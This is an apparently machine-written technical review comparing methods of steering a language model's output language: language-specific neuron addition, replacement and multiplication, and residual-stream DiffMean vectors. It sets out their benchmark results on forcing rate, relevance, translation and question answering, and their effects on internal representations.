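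A language with many language-specific neurons isn't necessarily easy to force. In the 5% selection from the base Llama model, Tibetan has 5,687 of them, more than any other language that Gurgurov and colleagues tested. Yet steering the instruction-tuned version with Tibetan neurons produced Tibetan in only 4.2% of cases. Since 1 in 32 questions (3.1%) was already in Tibetan, the edit may have achieved almost nothing. English has only 151 neurons, but steering with them produced English in 99.5% of cases. Zeroing the other languages' neurons may explain some of the high English rate, because Llama tends to default to English.

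For some reason, Llama answered in English only 3.7% of the time when prompted to do so, hardly more than the 3.1% of questions that were already in English. When asked a question in Russian and told to respond in English, it answered in Russian. The same instruction worked 89.1% of the time with Aya. This looks more like a problem with how Llama handled this prompt than a general weakness of prompting, and a better prompt might have reduced DiffMean's lead.

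### Relevance in the Aya results

In Aya, steering with LAPE neurons forced the target language more often than DiffMean did (91.3 against 80.7), but the answers were less relevant (82.1 against 92.1). Six languages (Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Swahili and Thai) account for nearly all of the gap in relevance. Averaged over the other 26 languages, relevance was 93.5 for LAPE neurons and 94.7 for DiffMean.

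Swahili is an extreme case. The neuron edit produced text that FastText identified as Swahili 99.5% of the time, but relevance fell to 14.2, so most of this text must have been useless. DiffMean forced Swahili only 34.1% of the time, but its relevance was 77.5.

DiffMean's higher relevance may come from failed edits rather than better Swahili. When an edit fails to change the language, the model often gives a good answer in the language of the question, and the judge gives it full marks. One of the weakest methods in the benchmark, which builds its vector by principal component analysis, has a relevance of 94.3 in Aya because it changes the language in only 3.7% of cases.

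The harmonic mean does not fully correct for this. Suppose a method produces fluent answers in the wrong language half the time and gibberish in the right language the other half. Its forcing rate, relevance and score are all 50, although it has produced no useful answers in the target language. The share of answers that are both relevant and in the target language would be more informative. *CLaS-Bench* could calculate this share from the same data but does not report it.

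### Replacement against a vector in the residual stream

Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, compared the replacement method of Kojima and colleagues with adding a vector to the residual stream. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the vector to add. For each language, they looked for a feature much more active on that language than on five others, and added the feature's vector, scaled by the difference in activity, which is close to DiffMean on a single feature.

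The models had to translate English sentences without being told the target language, as in Kojima and colleagues' test. Only the prompting baseline named the language. The table gives forcing rates averaged over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.

| Model | Replacement in selected neurons | Feature vector in residual stream | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
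| Gemma-2-9B | 25.0% | 91.4% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 90.6% | 94.8% |

The residual-stream edit was far more effective than replacement, but the comparison somewhat favours the edit because Zwirner and colleagues tried several features for each language and reported the one that did best on this same task.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B also depend heavily on the choice of neurons and the task. Replacement forced Chinese in only 1% of translations, while Gurgurov and colleagues found Chinese to be one of the easiest languages to force in the same base model. But Kojima and colleagues select neurons differently and do not zero the source-language neurons.

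Prompting was just as sensitive to the task. In a second test, Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an English passage and an English question and asked for the answer in another language. The prompt that names the language had worked 94.8% of the time for translation, but on this task it worked only 36% of the time for German, 29% for Spanish and 20% for Chinese. Steering worked 38%, 80% and 82% of the time, respectively. Using both raised the rates to 84%, 95% and 96%.

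### Why the rankings differ

Gurgurov and colleagues rank adding to neurons above DiffMean. *CLaS-Bench* ranks DiffMean above neuron steering in Llama and slightly below it in Aya. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, different scores, and different methods with the same names.

The most important difference is probably where DiffMean is applied. Residual-stream DiffMean from German to Japanese also subtracts the average contribution of the German neurons, which neuron-level DiffMean on the Japanese neurons leaves in place. Gurgurov and colleagues removed that contribution separately by zeroing the German neurons, which raised DiffMean's rate by 14 points.

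A residual-stream edit can also act through neurons that it doesn't edit. *CLaS-Bench* adds the vector at layer 20 in Llama, and most of the language-specific neurons are in later layers. Those neurons compute their activations from a residual stream that has been shifted toward Japanese, so each activation can still adjust to the current token, whereas neuron steering sets or shifts the activations directly. None of these studies measured how much of DiffMean's effect passes through the later neurons, but this would be easy to test by adding the vector at layer 20 while holding the Japanese neurons after it at their unedited values.

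Steering strength could change the ranking too. Gurgurov and colleagues used a strength of 1 for everything. *CLaS-Bench* uses 5 for DiffMean at layer 20 in Llama and 10 at layer 4 in Aya, with the vector rescaled to length 1. In Llama, a strength of 1 was enough in the early layers, but later layers needed more, and strong edits in early layers made the answers much less coherent. With a strength of 1 at layer 20, DiffMean could easily have ranked below the neuron method. Similarly, when Zwirner and colleagues halved the strength of their residual-stream edits, the forcing rate fell sharply.

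*CLaS-Bench* chose these layers and strengths by trying them on the benchmark itself. With so many answers per language, luck shouldn't affect the scores much, but they still show what each method can do after a search that a user may not be able to repeat. The search also favors methods with more settings. DiffMean has a layer and a strength to adjust, while the tests of LAPE that the paper describes vary only the number of neurons and whether to zero the others. Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in AxBench by choosing the strength on one set of instructions and testing it on another. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a criterion for choosing the layer, which could also make such comparisons depend less on a search.

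The sparse autoencoder result shows how sensitive the ranking is to these choices. *CLaS-Bench* gives DiffMean on sparse autoencoder features a score of only 42.3 in Llama, and suggests that this may be because the autoencoder loses information when it reconstructs the activations. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that lossy reconstruction can't simply be the reason, because the method adds the reconstruction error back. The low score may be due to the steering strength, since the benchmark's own tests found that a strength of 15 worked best at layer 25, but its list of final settings gives 5.

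In Llama, DiffMean scores higher than the neuron edit on both forcing and relevance, so the choice of metric doesn't change the order. In Aya, the neuron edit scores more than 10 points higher on the forcing rate, which is what Gurgurov and colleagues measured, but 10 points lower on relevance. The combined scores in Aya are only 1.1 points apart, and *CLaS-Bench* gives no estimate of uncertainty, so it's best to treat the two edits as tied there.

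Whether a model is base or instruction-tuned matters most for prompting. Gurgurov and colleagues had a base model answer short questions and did not compare their edits with a prompt that names the language. *CLaS-Bench* tested only instruction-tuned models and warns that base models may respond differently to steering. No model appears in both comparisons, as even the two Llamas were trained differently. The large difference between Llama and Aya also makes it risky to generalise from either. *LangFIR* (2026), which looks for language features using text in only one language, says *CLaS-Bench* shows that residual-stream DiffMean consistently beats more complex methods. That is roughly right for Llama but not for Aya.

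All of these studies used models released in 2024. Newer models may follow a request for a particular language more reliably, as Aya already does, which would leave less room for an edit to improve on a prompt.

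## Effects on translation, question answering and reasoning

Making a model write in Japanese doesn't necessarily make it better at answering in Japanese. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested addition on four standard benchmarks and reported gains on all of them. Other studies that edited similar neurons found little or no improvement. A benchmark score can rise because the model solves the task better or simply because it gives more of its answers in the right language and format.

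### Addition on four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Translate a sentence | BLEU |
| XQuAD | Answer a question with words from a passage | F1, based on word overlap with the correct answer |
| Belebele | Answer a question about a passage, with four options | Accuracy (25% by guessing) |
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Accuracy (33.3% by guessing) |

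Gurgurov and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) without examples or fine-tuning. The prompts were in English and named the language of the text, or both languages for translation. They added to the activations of one language's neurons at a time, repeating the test for each language and for selections of 1% to 5% of neurons.

They report "modest improvements (up to 10–20%) or neutral effects for most language pairs", and improvements of up to 10% for translation. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. A relative gain of 10% for French translation in Llama would raise BLEU by 2.8 points, from 27.6 before the edit. The figures are also the best of a very large number of results. Belebele alone has 4,410 combinations (21 test languages, 21 sets of neurons, five selections and two models), and some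 of these would show a gain by luck.

Raising the activations of the tested language's neurons usually improved results. Romance and Germanic languages also benefited from the neurons of other languages in the same family, on all four tasks. Gains across languages were more consistent for translation and question answering than for Belebele and XNLI, where the neurons of distant languages sometimes lowered accuracy. Some Romance and Germanic languages also improved with Chinese or Tibetan neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest this is because the Chinese and Tibetan sets of neurons are large and partly overlap with the others.

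Results in Hindi and Urdu improved with edits to almost any language's neurons. The suggested reason is that single neurons encode several concepts, so an edit meant for one language can also help another. Urdu wasn't among the 21 languages for which Gurgurov and colleagues selected neurons, so none of the Urdu gains came from Urdu neurons.

### Replacement after fine-tuning

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with the same two models in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They fine-tuned each model on English training data, then tested it in other languages while replacing the activations of the test language's neurons with fixed values. The table shows XNLI accuracy and XQuAD F1 for neurons selected by LAPE, with each neuron's activation replaced by its mean.

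| Test | Llama, unedited | Llama, replaced | Mistral, unedited | Mistral, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 64.1 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 |

Eight of the twelve scores fell, and the largest gain was 2.2 points. Replacing activations with the 90th percentile did no better overall. A second way of selecting neurons raised Llama's F1 for Chinese to 80.7 but lowered Mistral's for Vietnamese to 43.3. Mondal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons in the feed-forward layers worked no better than fine-tuning random ones.

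They conclude that these neurons also carry information about the task, which replacement overwrites. They also say that zeroing the neurons doesn't hurt task performance much, which is true of most of their XNLI results. But on XQuAD, zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered Llama's F1 for Hindi from 64.1 to 49.9 and Mistral's for Vietnamese from 74.6 to 45.0. The models needed these neurons to answer questions, even though raising the activations didn't help.

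### Explaining the disagreement

Gurgurov and colleagues give three reasons why they found gains and Mondal and colleagues didn't:

- They tested a larger and more diverse set of languages.
- Addition preserves more of the original context than replacement.
- They did not fine-tune the models on the tasks.

The two studies differ in all three ways at once, and Gurgurov and colleagues did not test the differences separately. They did not run replacement on the four benchmarks or addition on fine-tuned models.

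The choice of languages can't be the whole explanation, because both studies include Hindi. Hindi results improved with nearly every set of neurons in one study and hardly at all in the other.

Fine-tuning looks like a better explanation given the unedited scores. In tests by Gurgurov and colleagues, unedited Llama scored 13.0% on XNLI in Urdu and 28.9% in Hindi, both below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Unedited Mistral-Nemo scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in all 15 languages, including English. After fine-tuning on English examples, Llama scored 70.0% in Urdu and Mistral-Nemo scored 66.8%.

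A score of 13% is hard to explain by poor reasoning alone, since guessing among three options would score about 33%. Llama was supposed to reply with the number or name of an option, and it probably often replied with something else. If so, an edit that made it pick an option more often could raise the score by 20 points without improving its grasp of Urdu. This would also explain why it didn't matter much which language's neurons were raised. Gurgurov and colleagues don't report how many answers were valid, so this is an inference. Raising the same number of random neurons would be a useful control.

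Translation scores could also improve a lot for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of the language. Gurgurov and colleagues report BLEU scores for unedited Llama of 17.6 for German, 15.4 for Spanish and 27.6 for French. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues got 37.6, 31.0 and 44.0 from the same base model with a different prompt, on 100 sentences per language (*Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*). One possible reason for the lower scores is that base models often keep writing after finishing a translation, which lowers BLEU.

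This objection applies less to Belebele. Unedited Llama scored between 54% and 85% in every language except Tibetan, so it must usually have given valid answers. Addition had mixed effects on this benchmark.

### Changing the language or improving the answer

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested replacement without fine-tuning in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the activations of one language's neurons with the stored maximum, which was one of the two most effective edits in their steering test. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each range runs from the lowest model average to the highest.

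| Benchmark | Neurons of the language being tested | Neurons of another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (exam questions) | +0.16 to +1.02 | −1.03 to +0.54 |
| XWinograd (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.76 to +1.27 | −7.19 to −3.38 |
| XCOPA (likely causes and effects) | −0.44 to +0.13 | −5.98 to −1.43 |

Individual languages gained up to 10%, and XCOPA scores improved for some languages with little training data, such as Quechua and Swahili. But on average, raising a language's own neurons made almost no difference, and raising another language's neurons usually lowered performance. These losses don't directly contradict the gains within language families that Gurgurov and colleagues found, because replacing activations with the maximum is a different edit from adding the mean.

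Fine-tuning therefore isn't the only reason that replacement fails to help. But the models and tasks differed, so the results don't show whether addition would have done better.

The same paper's translation test gives clearer evidence of what the edit does. The models translated from English, and the prompt either named the target language or just called it "the target language". In both cases, the researchers raised the activations of the target language's neurons. The table shows the average change in BLEU, calculated from the paper's results for 16 target languages.

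| Model | Language named | Language not named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | −0.70 | +1.84 |
| Gemma2-9B | −1.20 | +1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.07 | +2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.15 | +8.55 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B | −0.18 | +6.37 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | −0.63 | +10.06 |

The edit helped a lot when the prompt didn't name the language, but made little difference or did harm when the prompt did name it. For Indonesian in SeaLLMs-v3-7B, the unedited model scored 0.5 BLEU without the language name and 30.0 with it. The edit alone raised the score to 26.9, almost as much as naming the language did. Applying the edit when the prompt already named Indonesian raised the score by only 0.6, which suggests that the edit didn't make the model much better at writing Indonesian.

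Zwirner and colleagues found something similar in Llama. Their residual-stream edit produced German translations nearly as often as a prompt that named the language, but the BLEU score was 18.3, compared with 37.6 for the prompt. Scores for Spanish, French and Chinese were also about half those from prompting, and the Japanese score was a third.

In their question-answering test, where the passage and question were in English, GPT-4 also judged whether each answer was correct.

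| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, among those | Correct, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 71% | 27% |
| | Prompt | 36% | 75% | 27% |
| | Both | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| | Prompt | 29% | 62% | 18% |
| | Both | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| | Prompt | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| | Both | 96% | 57% | 55% |

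In Chinese, steering produced more than three times as many correct answers as the prompt, entirely because the model answered in Chinese more often. Among the answers in Chinese, a slightly smaller share were correct with steering than with the prompt. The difference is too small to mean much, since only 20 of the 100 prompted answers were in Chinese, but this test provides no evidence that steering alone made the answers more accurate.

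Some studies of other kinds of steering report better reasoning. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a vector while the model reads a prompt that contains worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose or stayed the same in 11 of 12 languages on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 13 of 14 on XNLI. Adding the vector only at the tokens of the worked examples gave the best results, so the gain can't come from steering each word of the answer directly, although the edited examples could still affect the answer's language or format. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) also reports higher average accuracy on XNLI, XCOPA and a paraphrase test after steering with sparse autoencoder features, though accuracy on XCOPA in Chinese fell by half a point.

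### Removing language-specific neurons

Replacing the activations of a language's neurons can lower task performance even if raising them doesn't improve it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaced the activations of one language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their means on other languages. When LAPE selected the neurons, accuracy in that language fell by an average of 2.75 points on Belebele and 6.96 on MGSM, compared with only 0.07 and 0.88 in other languages. When the paper's own method selected them, accuracy fell by 4.94 and 9.44 points, with almost no effect on other languages.

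These neurons clearly contribute to performance in their own language, but they aren't necessarily too weak in the unedited model, and the paper treats improving performance as a separate problem. Other neurons matter too. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) studied neurons that it links to the model's transitions between internal representations of different languages. Switching off 1,000 neurons of one type significantly lowered scores on a knowledge and reasoning test in Japanese, Korean and French, while switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had a negligible effect.

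### Comparing the edits on the same tasks

Gurgurov and colleagues compared addition, replacement and DiffMean on language forcing, but ran only addition on the four benchmarks. A direct comparison would apply all three edits to the same neurons on the same tasks, with similar changes in mean activation. It would also need to count answers in the wrong language or format separately from wrong answers.

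Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026) come closest to this in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, where they compare multiplication with mean replacement. They multiply the output of each language-specific neuron, after the gate product, by $1 + \alpha$, and the outputs of neurons shared between languages by a number slightly below one. They edit only a few late layers and choose $\alpha$ for each task. The table shows average scores for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

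| Benchmark | Llama: unedited | Replacement | Multiplication | Qwen: unedited | Replacement | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| XStoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 83.4 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| PAWS-X (recognising paraphrases) | 65.7 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| Harry Potter quiz | 51.6 | 47.8 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
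| XQuAD | 26.9 | 27.0 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 33.9 |

Multiplication beat replacement on every benchmark in both models, though often by less than a point. Pokharel and colleagues think this is because multiplication keeps the variation that replacement removes. But their method also weakens the shared neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying instead of replacing.

Pokharel and colleagues got their best results on XStoryCloze and XQuAD with $\alpha = -1$, which removes the language-specific neurons by multiplying their activations by zero. Gurgurov and colleagues also report gains on XQuAD, but from strengthening such neurons. The two studies select neurons differently and use different versions of Llama, but a stronger representation of the language seems unlikely to explain both gains.

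The paper's examples suggest that at least some of the XQuAD gain came from shorter answers. When asked in German whose English translation of the Bible was influenced by Luther's, unedited Llama correctly wrote "William Tyndale" and then continued for another 13 words. After the edit, it wrote only the name. If the reference answer is those two words, F1 rises from 0.24 to 1, although both answers were correct.

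On XNLI, Pokharel and colleagues took the most probable of the three labels as the model's answer, so every answer was valid. Llama's 2.6-point gain therefore needs another explanation, which could be better inference or just a weaker preference for one of the labels.

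## Does addition preserve internal representations better than replacement?

Gurgurov and colleagues call addition "less destructive" than replacement. They say addition forced more answers "likely because it is less disruptive to the model's internal representations", but they measured only the forcing rate, not disruption.

### Four meanings of "preserve"

An edit could preserve at least four different things:

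- The edited neuron's variation from token to token. Addition always keeps this and replacement always removes it.
- The values of neurons that the researcher didn't edit. Neurons in the same feed-forward layer all compute their activations from the layer's input, not from each other, so both edits leave their neighbours in that layer alone. Neither edit leaves later layers alone, because those layers read a residual stream that the edit has changed.
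- The normality of the model's whole state. This depends on combinations of activations, since every neuron can have an ordinary value in a combination that normal text never produces.
- The content and fluency of the answer.

Without further measurement, the only advantage of addition over replacement that Gurgurov and colleagues can point to is that it preserves variation in the edited neuron's activation. Their phrase "internal representations" suggests that it preserves the model's whole internal state.

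A good standard for judging the edited state is how the unedited model represents Japanese text with the same meaning. The unedited run on the German question is a poorer standard, because if the later layers looked exactly as they did in that run, the model would answer in German and the edit would have failed.

### The argument for addition

The case for addition has three premises and a conclusion:

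1. Replacement erases an edited neuron's variation between tokens.
2. Later layers use the information in that variation.
3. Addition keeps the variation.
4. Addition therefore damages the model less than replacement does.

Replacement erases the variation in $a_j$, although in a gated model the neuron's contribution still varies with $u_j$. Addition keeps that variation in $a_j$, at least at the neuron itself. Later layers may receive a weaker version, because Llama rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length before each layer takes it as input. If the added vector is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, rescaling shrinks everything else to about 71% of its former size. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector in the residual stream often has to be at least as long as the activations.

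There is also less variation to preserve than the argument implies. Most Japanese neurons are inactive on German text, and if a neuron's activation is zero, adding 0.8 and replacing it with 0.8 give the same result. The two edits should therefore have nearly the same effect while the model reads the question. They differ mostly after the model has written some Japanese and the neurons start responding to it. If preserved variation explains addition's higher forcing rate, the advantage should appear as the answer proceeds, not at its first token. Gurgurov and colleagues report only the language of whole answers, so we can't tell from their results when the advantage appears.

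### Do later layers need the variation?

If a neuron encodes only the language of the text, its activation should be about the same on every Japanese token. Setting the activation to its mean over Japanese tokens would then lose almost no information.

The way LAPE selects neurons makes this unlikely. LAPE can label a neuron as Japanese even if it is inactive on over 40% of Japanese tokens, so the neuron's activation also distinguishes some Japanese tokens from others. Many of these neurons seem to respond to script, and Japanese text mixes several scripts.

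The best way to test the objection is to fix a language's neurons at their average while the model works in that language. This removes their variation but leaves their average level roughly unchanged. When Kojima and colleagues did this for German translation, BLEU fell by about a quarter.

In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three multilingual models. They selected the neurons that best distinguish a language from others, as measured by AUROC, and fixed them at their mean activation on text in that language. They tried between 100 and 5,000 neurons for each of five languages and measured perplexity on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia in the same language. Perplexity rose as they fixed more neurons, so holding the Spanish neurons at their Spanish average, for example, made the models worse at predicting Spanish.

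However, the averages may have been too high. Sundar and colleagues take their method from Suau and colleagues, who record only a neuron's highest activation in each sentence. If the fixed value is an average of these peaks, the edit raised the neurons' activations as well as removing their variation, and either change could have raised perplexity. Kojima and colleagues averaged over tokens, so their result doesn't have this problem.

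These results make it likely that later layers use some of the variation. But neither study tested addition on the same text. Addition would have roughly doubled the neurons' mean activation there, which could have done more harm than removing the variation.

In Li and Janson's terms, replacement both deletes information and spoofs, meaning it inserts false information. Addition deletes nothing but usually inserts more false information than replacement does. In their test on GPT-2, deletion caused the smaller part of the damage. If the same holds for language-specific neurons, addition avoids that smaller part but may increase the damage from spoofing.

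Li and Janson also distinguish two kinds of spoofing. In the first, the model treats the text as if it were some other text. In the second, the false information conflicts with information from the rest of the model, so later activations become incoherent. Language forcing aims for the first kind, but switching on Japanese neurons while the model reads German risks the second, whether the edit adds to activations or replaces them.

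### Normal values and overshooting

A second objection is that addition can push a neuron far above its normal range, while replacement with a mean keeps it at a normal value. We can compare the two errors on Japanese text. Let $y_t$ be a neuron's natural activation at token $t$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Replacement with $\mu$ and addition of $\mu$ then miss the natural activation by

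$$\text{replacement: } \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu - y_t)^2} = \sigma, \qquad \text{addition: } (y_t + \mu) - y_t = \mu$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and the error for replacement is a root mean square. Replacement therefore lands closer to the natural activations whenever $\sigma$ is smaller than $\mu$.

With natural activations of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, replacement has a root-mean-square error of 0.49 and addition has one of 0.8. With activations of 0, 0, 0 and 3.2, which have the same mean, the error for replacement rises to 1.39 while the error for addition stays at 0.8. So addition does better with neurons that respond strongly to a few tokens, and replacement with neurons that respond steadily. Gurgurov and colleagues don't report which kind is more common among the neurons LAPE selects, though this would be easy to check because LAPE already requires running the model on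 large amounts of text.

Overshooting comes from adding too much, so a lower steering strength can reduce it, though it also weakens the push towards Japanese. In the first example, adding half the mean would be off by 0.4, less than with replacement.

Defenders of addition can also reply that a mean isn't necessarily a normal value. If a neuron's activation is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, its mean is 1, which never occurs. Means can also produce abnormal combinations. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on Chinese characters and 0 on the other Japanese characters, and a second neuron does the reverse. If both types are equally common, both means are 0.5, although the two neurons never have equal activations.

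| Type of character | Natural activations | Replacement | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Other | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

Addition and replacement produce pairs of activations that are equally far from a natural pair (0.71). But only addition preserves the information in these two neurons that later layers can use to identify the type of character the model is processing. Distance from natural activations therefore doesn't fully measure the damage an edit does.

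*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that activation patching that copies only some of a state's values is guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every combination of individually normal values is also normal. For example, suppose the natural states for some type of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. A language model is unlikely to meet the condition, because the activations of different neurons are correlated.

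### What replacement does to sentence embeddings

Sundar and colleagues also examined the model's whole internal state after replacement. They ran sentences in 22 languages through the original and edited models and computed an embedding of each sentence from the last layer. They set 100 neurons to fixed values in Bloom-7b and 2,000 in each of the other two models.

The table shows the average cosine distance between languages, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. It also shows how often a sentence's nearest embedding was that of its paraphrase in the same language. In the mixed test, the original model produced the sentence's embedding and the edited model produced the candidates' embeddings.

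| Model | Distance, original | Distance, edited | Paraphrase found, original | Paraphrase found, edited | Paraphrase found, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8b | 0.72 | 0.19 | 85% | 86% | 64% |
| Bloom-7b | 0.72 | 0.17 | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| PolyLM-13b | 0.85 | 0.56 | 52% | 56% | 41% |

(The distances are averages over edits towards five languages. The paraphrase results are for the edit towards Spanish.)

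Fixing the neurons moved every language into a new region, where the languages were closer together, rather than to where the original model represents the target language. Paraphrases were still easy to match within the new region but much harder between the two regions. Replacement therefore changed the whole state considerably but kept much of the sentences' content.

Adding the same long vector to every embedding makes them all point in a similar direction, so the smaller distances don't by themselves show that the edit made the languages more alike in any interesting way. If the original embeddings have length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to them, a length of 1.67 is enough to reduce a distance of 0.72 to 0.19. Addition could easily have the same effect, so the smaller distances aren't evidence against replacement in particular.

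But a simple shift like this would leave the nearest match unchanged, and other results suggest that something more happened. Bloom's accuracy fell to 33% in the mixed test. Translations also became easier to find when the search sentence was in the target language, with median gains of 32% in Aya and 14% in Bloom but only 0.5% in PolyLM. When Sundar and colleagues gave the same fixed values to randomly chosen neurons, translations became harder to find in Aya and PolyLM, so the benefit depended on which neurons they fixed.

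They tested no additive edit. Their results show that replacement doesn't preserve the whole state, but not that addition preserves it any better.

### What addition does to the residual stream

Evidence about addition comes mostly from adding vectors to the residual stream. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a state steered this way almost surely matches no state that a prompt could produce. Prompts are finite sequences of tokens, so there are only countably many, and each produces one point in a continuous space. A steered state has zero probability of landing exactly on any of these points. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors.

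The theorem concerns only exact matches, so even a state that differs from a natural one by a billionth counts as unreachable. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. They also don't consider replacement, but much the same reasoning would probably apply to it.

Their measurements are more informative. In three small models, they tried to recover prompts from activations, one token at a time, and succeeded for every prompt when the activations were unedited. After they added steering vectors, no token produced a matching activation, and even the closest was quite far away. Yet the closest token was usually the original one, even with strong steering. This supports the claim that addition keeps information about the current token, although their vectors steered refusal and personality, not language.

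Grant and colleagues point out that moving the state outside its natural range isn't always harmful, because later layers may ignore the direction of the move. The edit can do harm if it activates something that natural inputs never activate. They illustrate this with a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three units sum to more than zero. Two natural inputs belong to class A and two to class B, and the edit adds the difference between the class means to a class B input.

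| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, after addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Replacement with the class A mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Addition turns both class B inputs into class A. With the first input, it succeeds only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the paper's weights. Replacement with the class A mean fails because the average of the two class A inputs is too weak to activate either of the units that normally detect them.

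In this network, addition succeeds more often partly because it pushes activations outside their natural range. The example is artificial, but a forcing rate can't rule out the same explanation in a real model. Grant and colleagues also show that an abnormally active unit can have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another, so a few good outputs don't rule it out either.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding a difference of means produced states further from natural ones than the natural baseline, although the edit had the intended effect on behaviour.

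### Does leaving the natural range hurt the output?

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength of several methods, including DiffMean, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They paired each question with two matching answers, one expressing a concept and the other expressing its opposite. They used the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure the model's preference for the concept, and the sum to measure what they call utility. Stronger steering raised preference until it levelled off, but utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased in either direction.

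Xu and colleagues assume that the fall happens because strong steering pushes activations away from those the model learned to handle. Curves derived from this assumption fit the data well, but a good fit doesn't establish the cause. Their utility measure counts only the two prepared answers, so it falls if the model switches to an equally good answer in different words.

Bringing activations back towards the natural range is a more direct test. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* does this with a diffusion model, which can turn an unlikely activation into a more likely one. In an 8-billion-parameter base Llama model, this gave a better trade-off between concept strength and fluency than steering with sparse autoencoder features alone. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses simpler safeguards, including a limit that stops a feature from exceeding its natural range. With the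 same steering, switching these safeguards on made the text more fluent.

The path of an edit matters as well as its length. Addition moves activations in a straight line, but natural activations can lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared the two paths on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and found that following the curve produced more natural outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage when steering a model's predictions towards a chosen probability distribution.

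These studies are good evidence that overshooting is a drawback of addition. None of them compares addition with replacement, so they don't show which method has worse drawbacks.

The most successful version of language arithmetic also isn't purely additive, because it zeroes the source-language neurons, which erases all their variation. Researchers often consider zeroing harsher than replacing activations with their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that removing even an irrelevant component can give later layers abnormal input, while replacing it with its mean still supplies the information common to most inputs. But zero may be a fairly natural value here. German neurons are mostly inactive on Japanese text, so zeroing them probably brings them close to their state when the model reads Japanese.

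### A test at equal forcing rates

Testing whether addition is less disruptive than replacement would require comparing the two edits when they are equally effective. A researcher would first vary the steering strength of each edit, on the same neurons and questions, until both succeed at the same rate.

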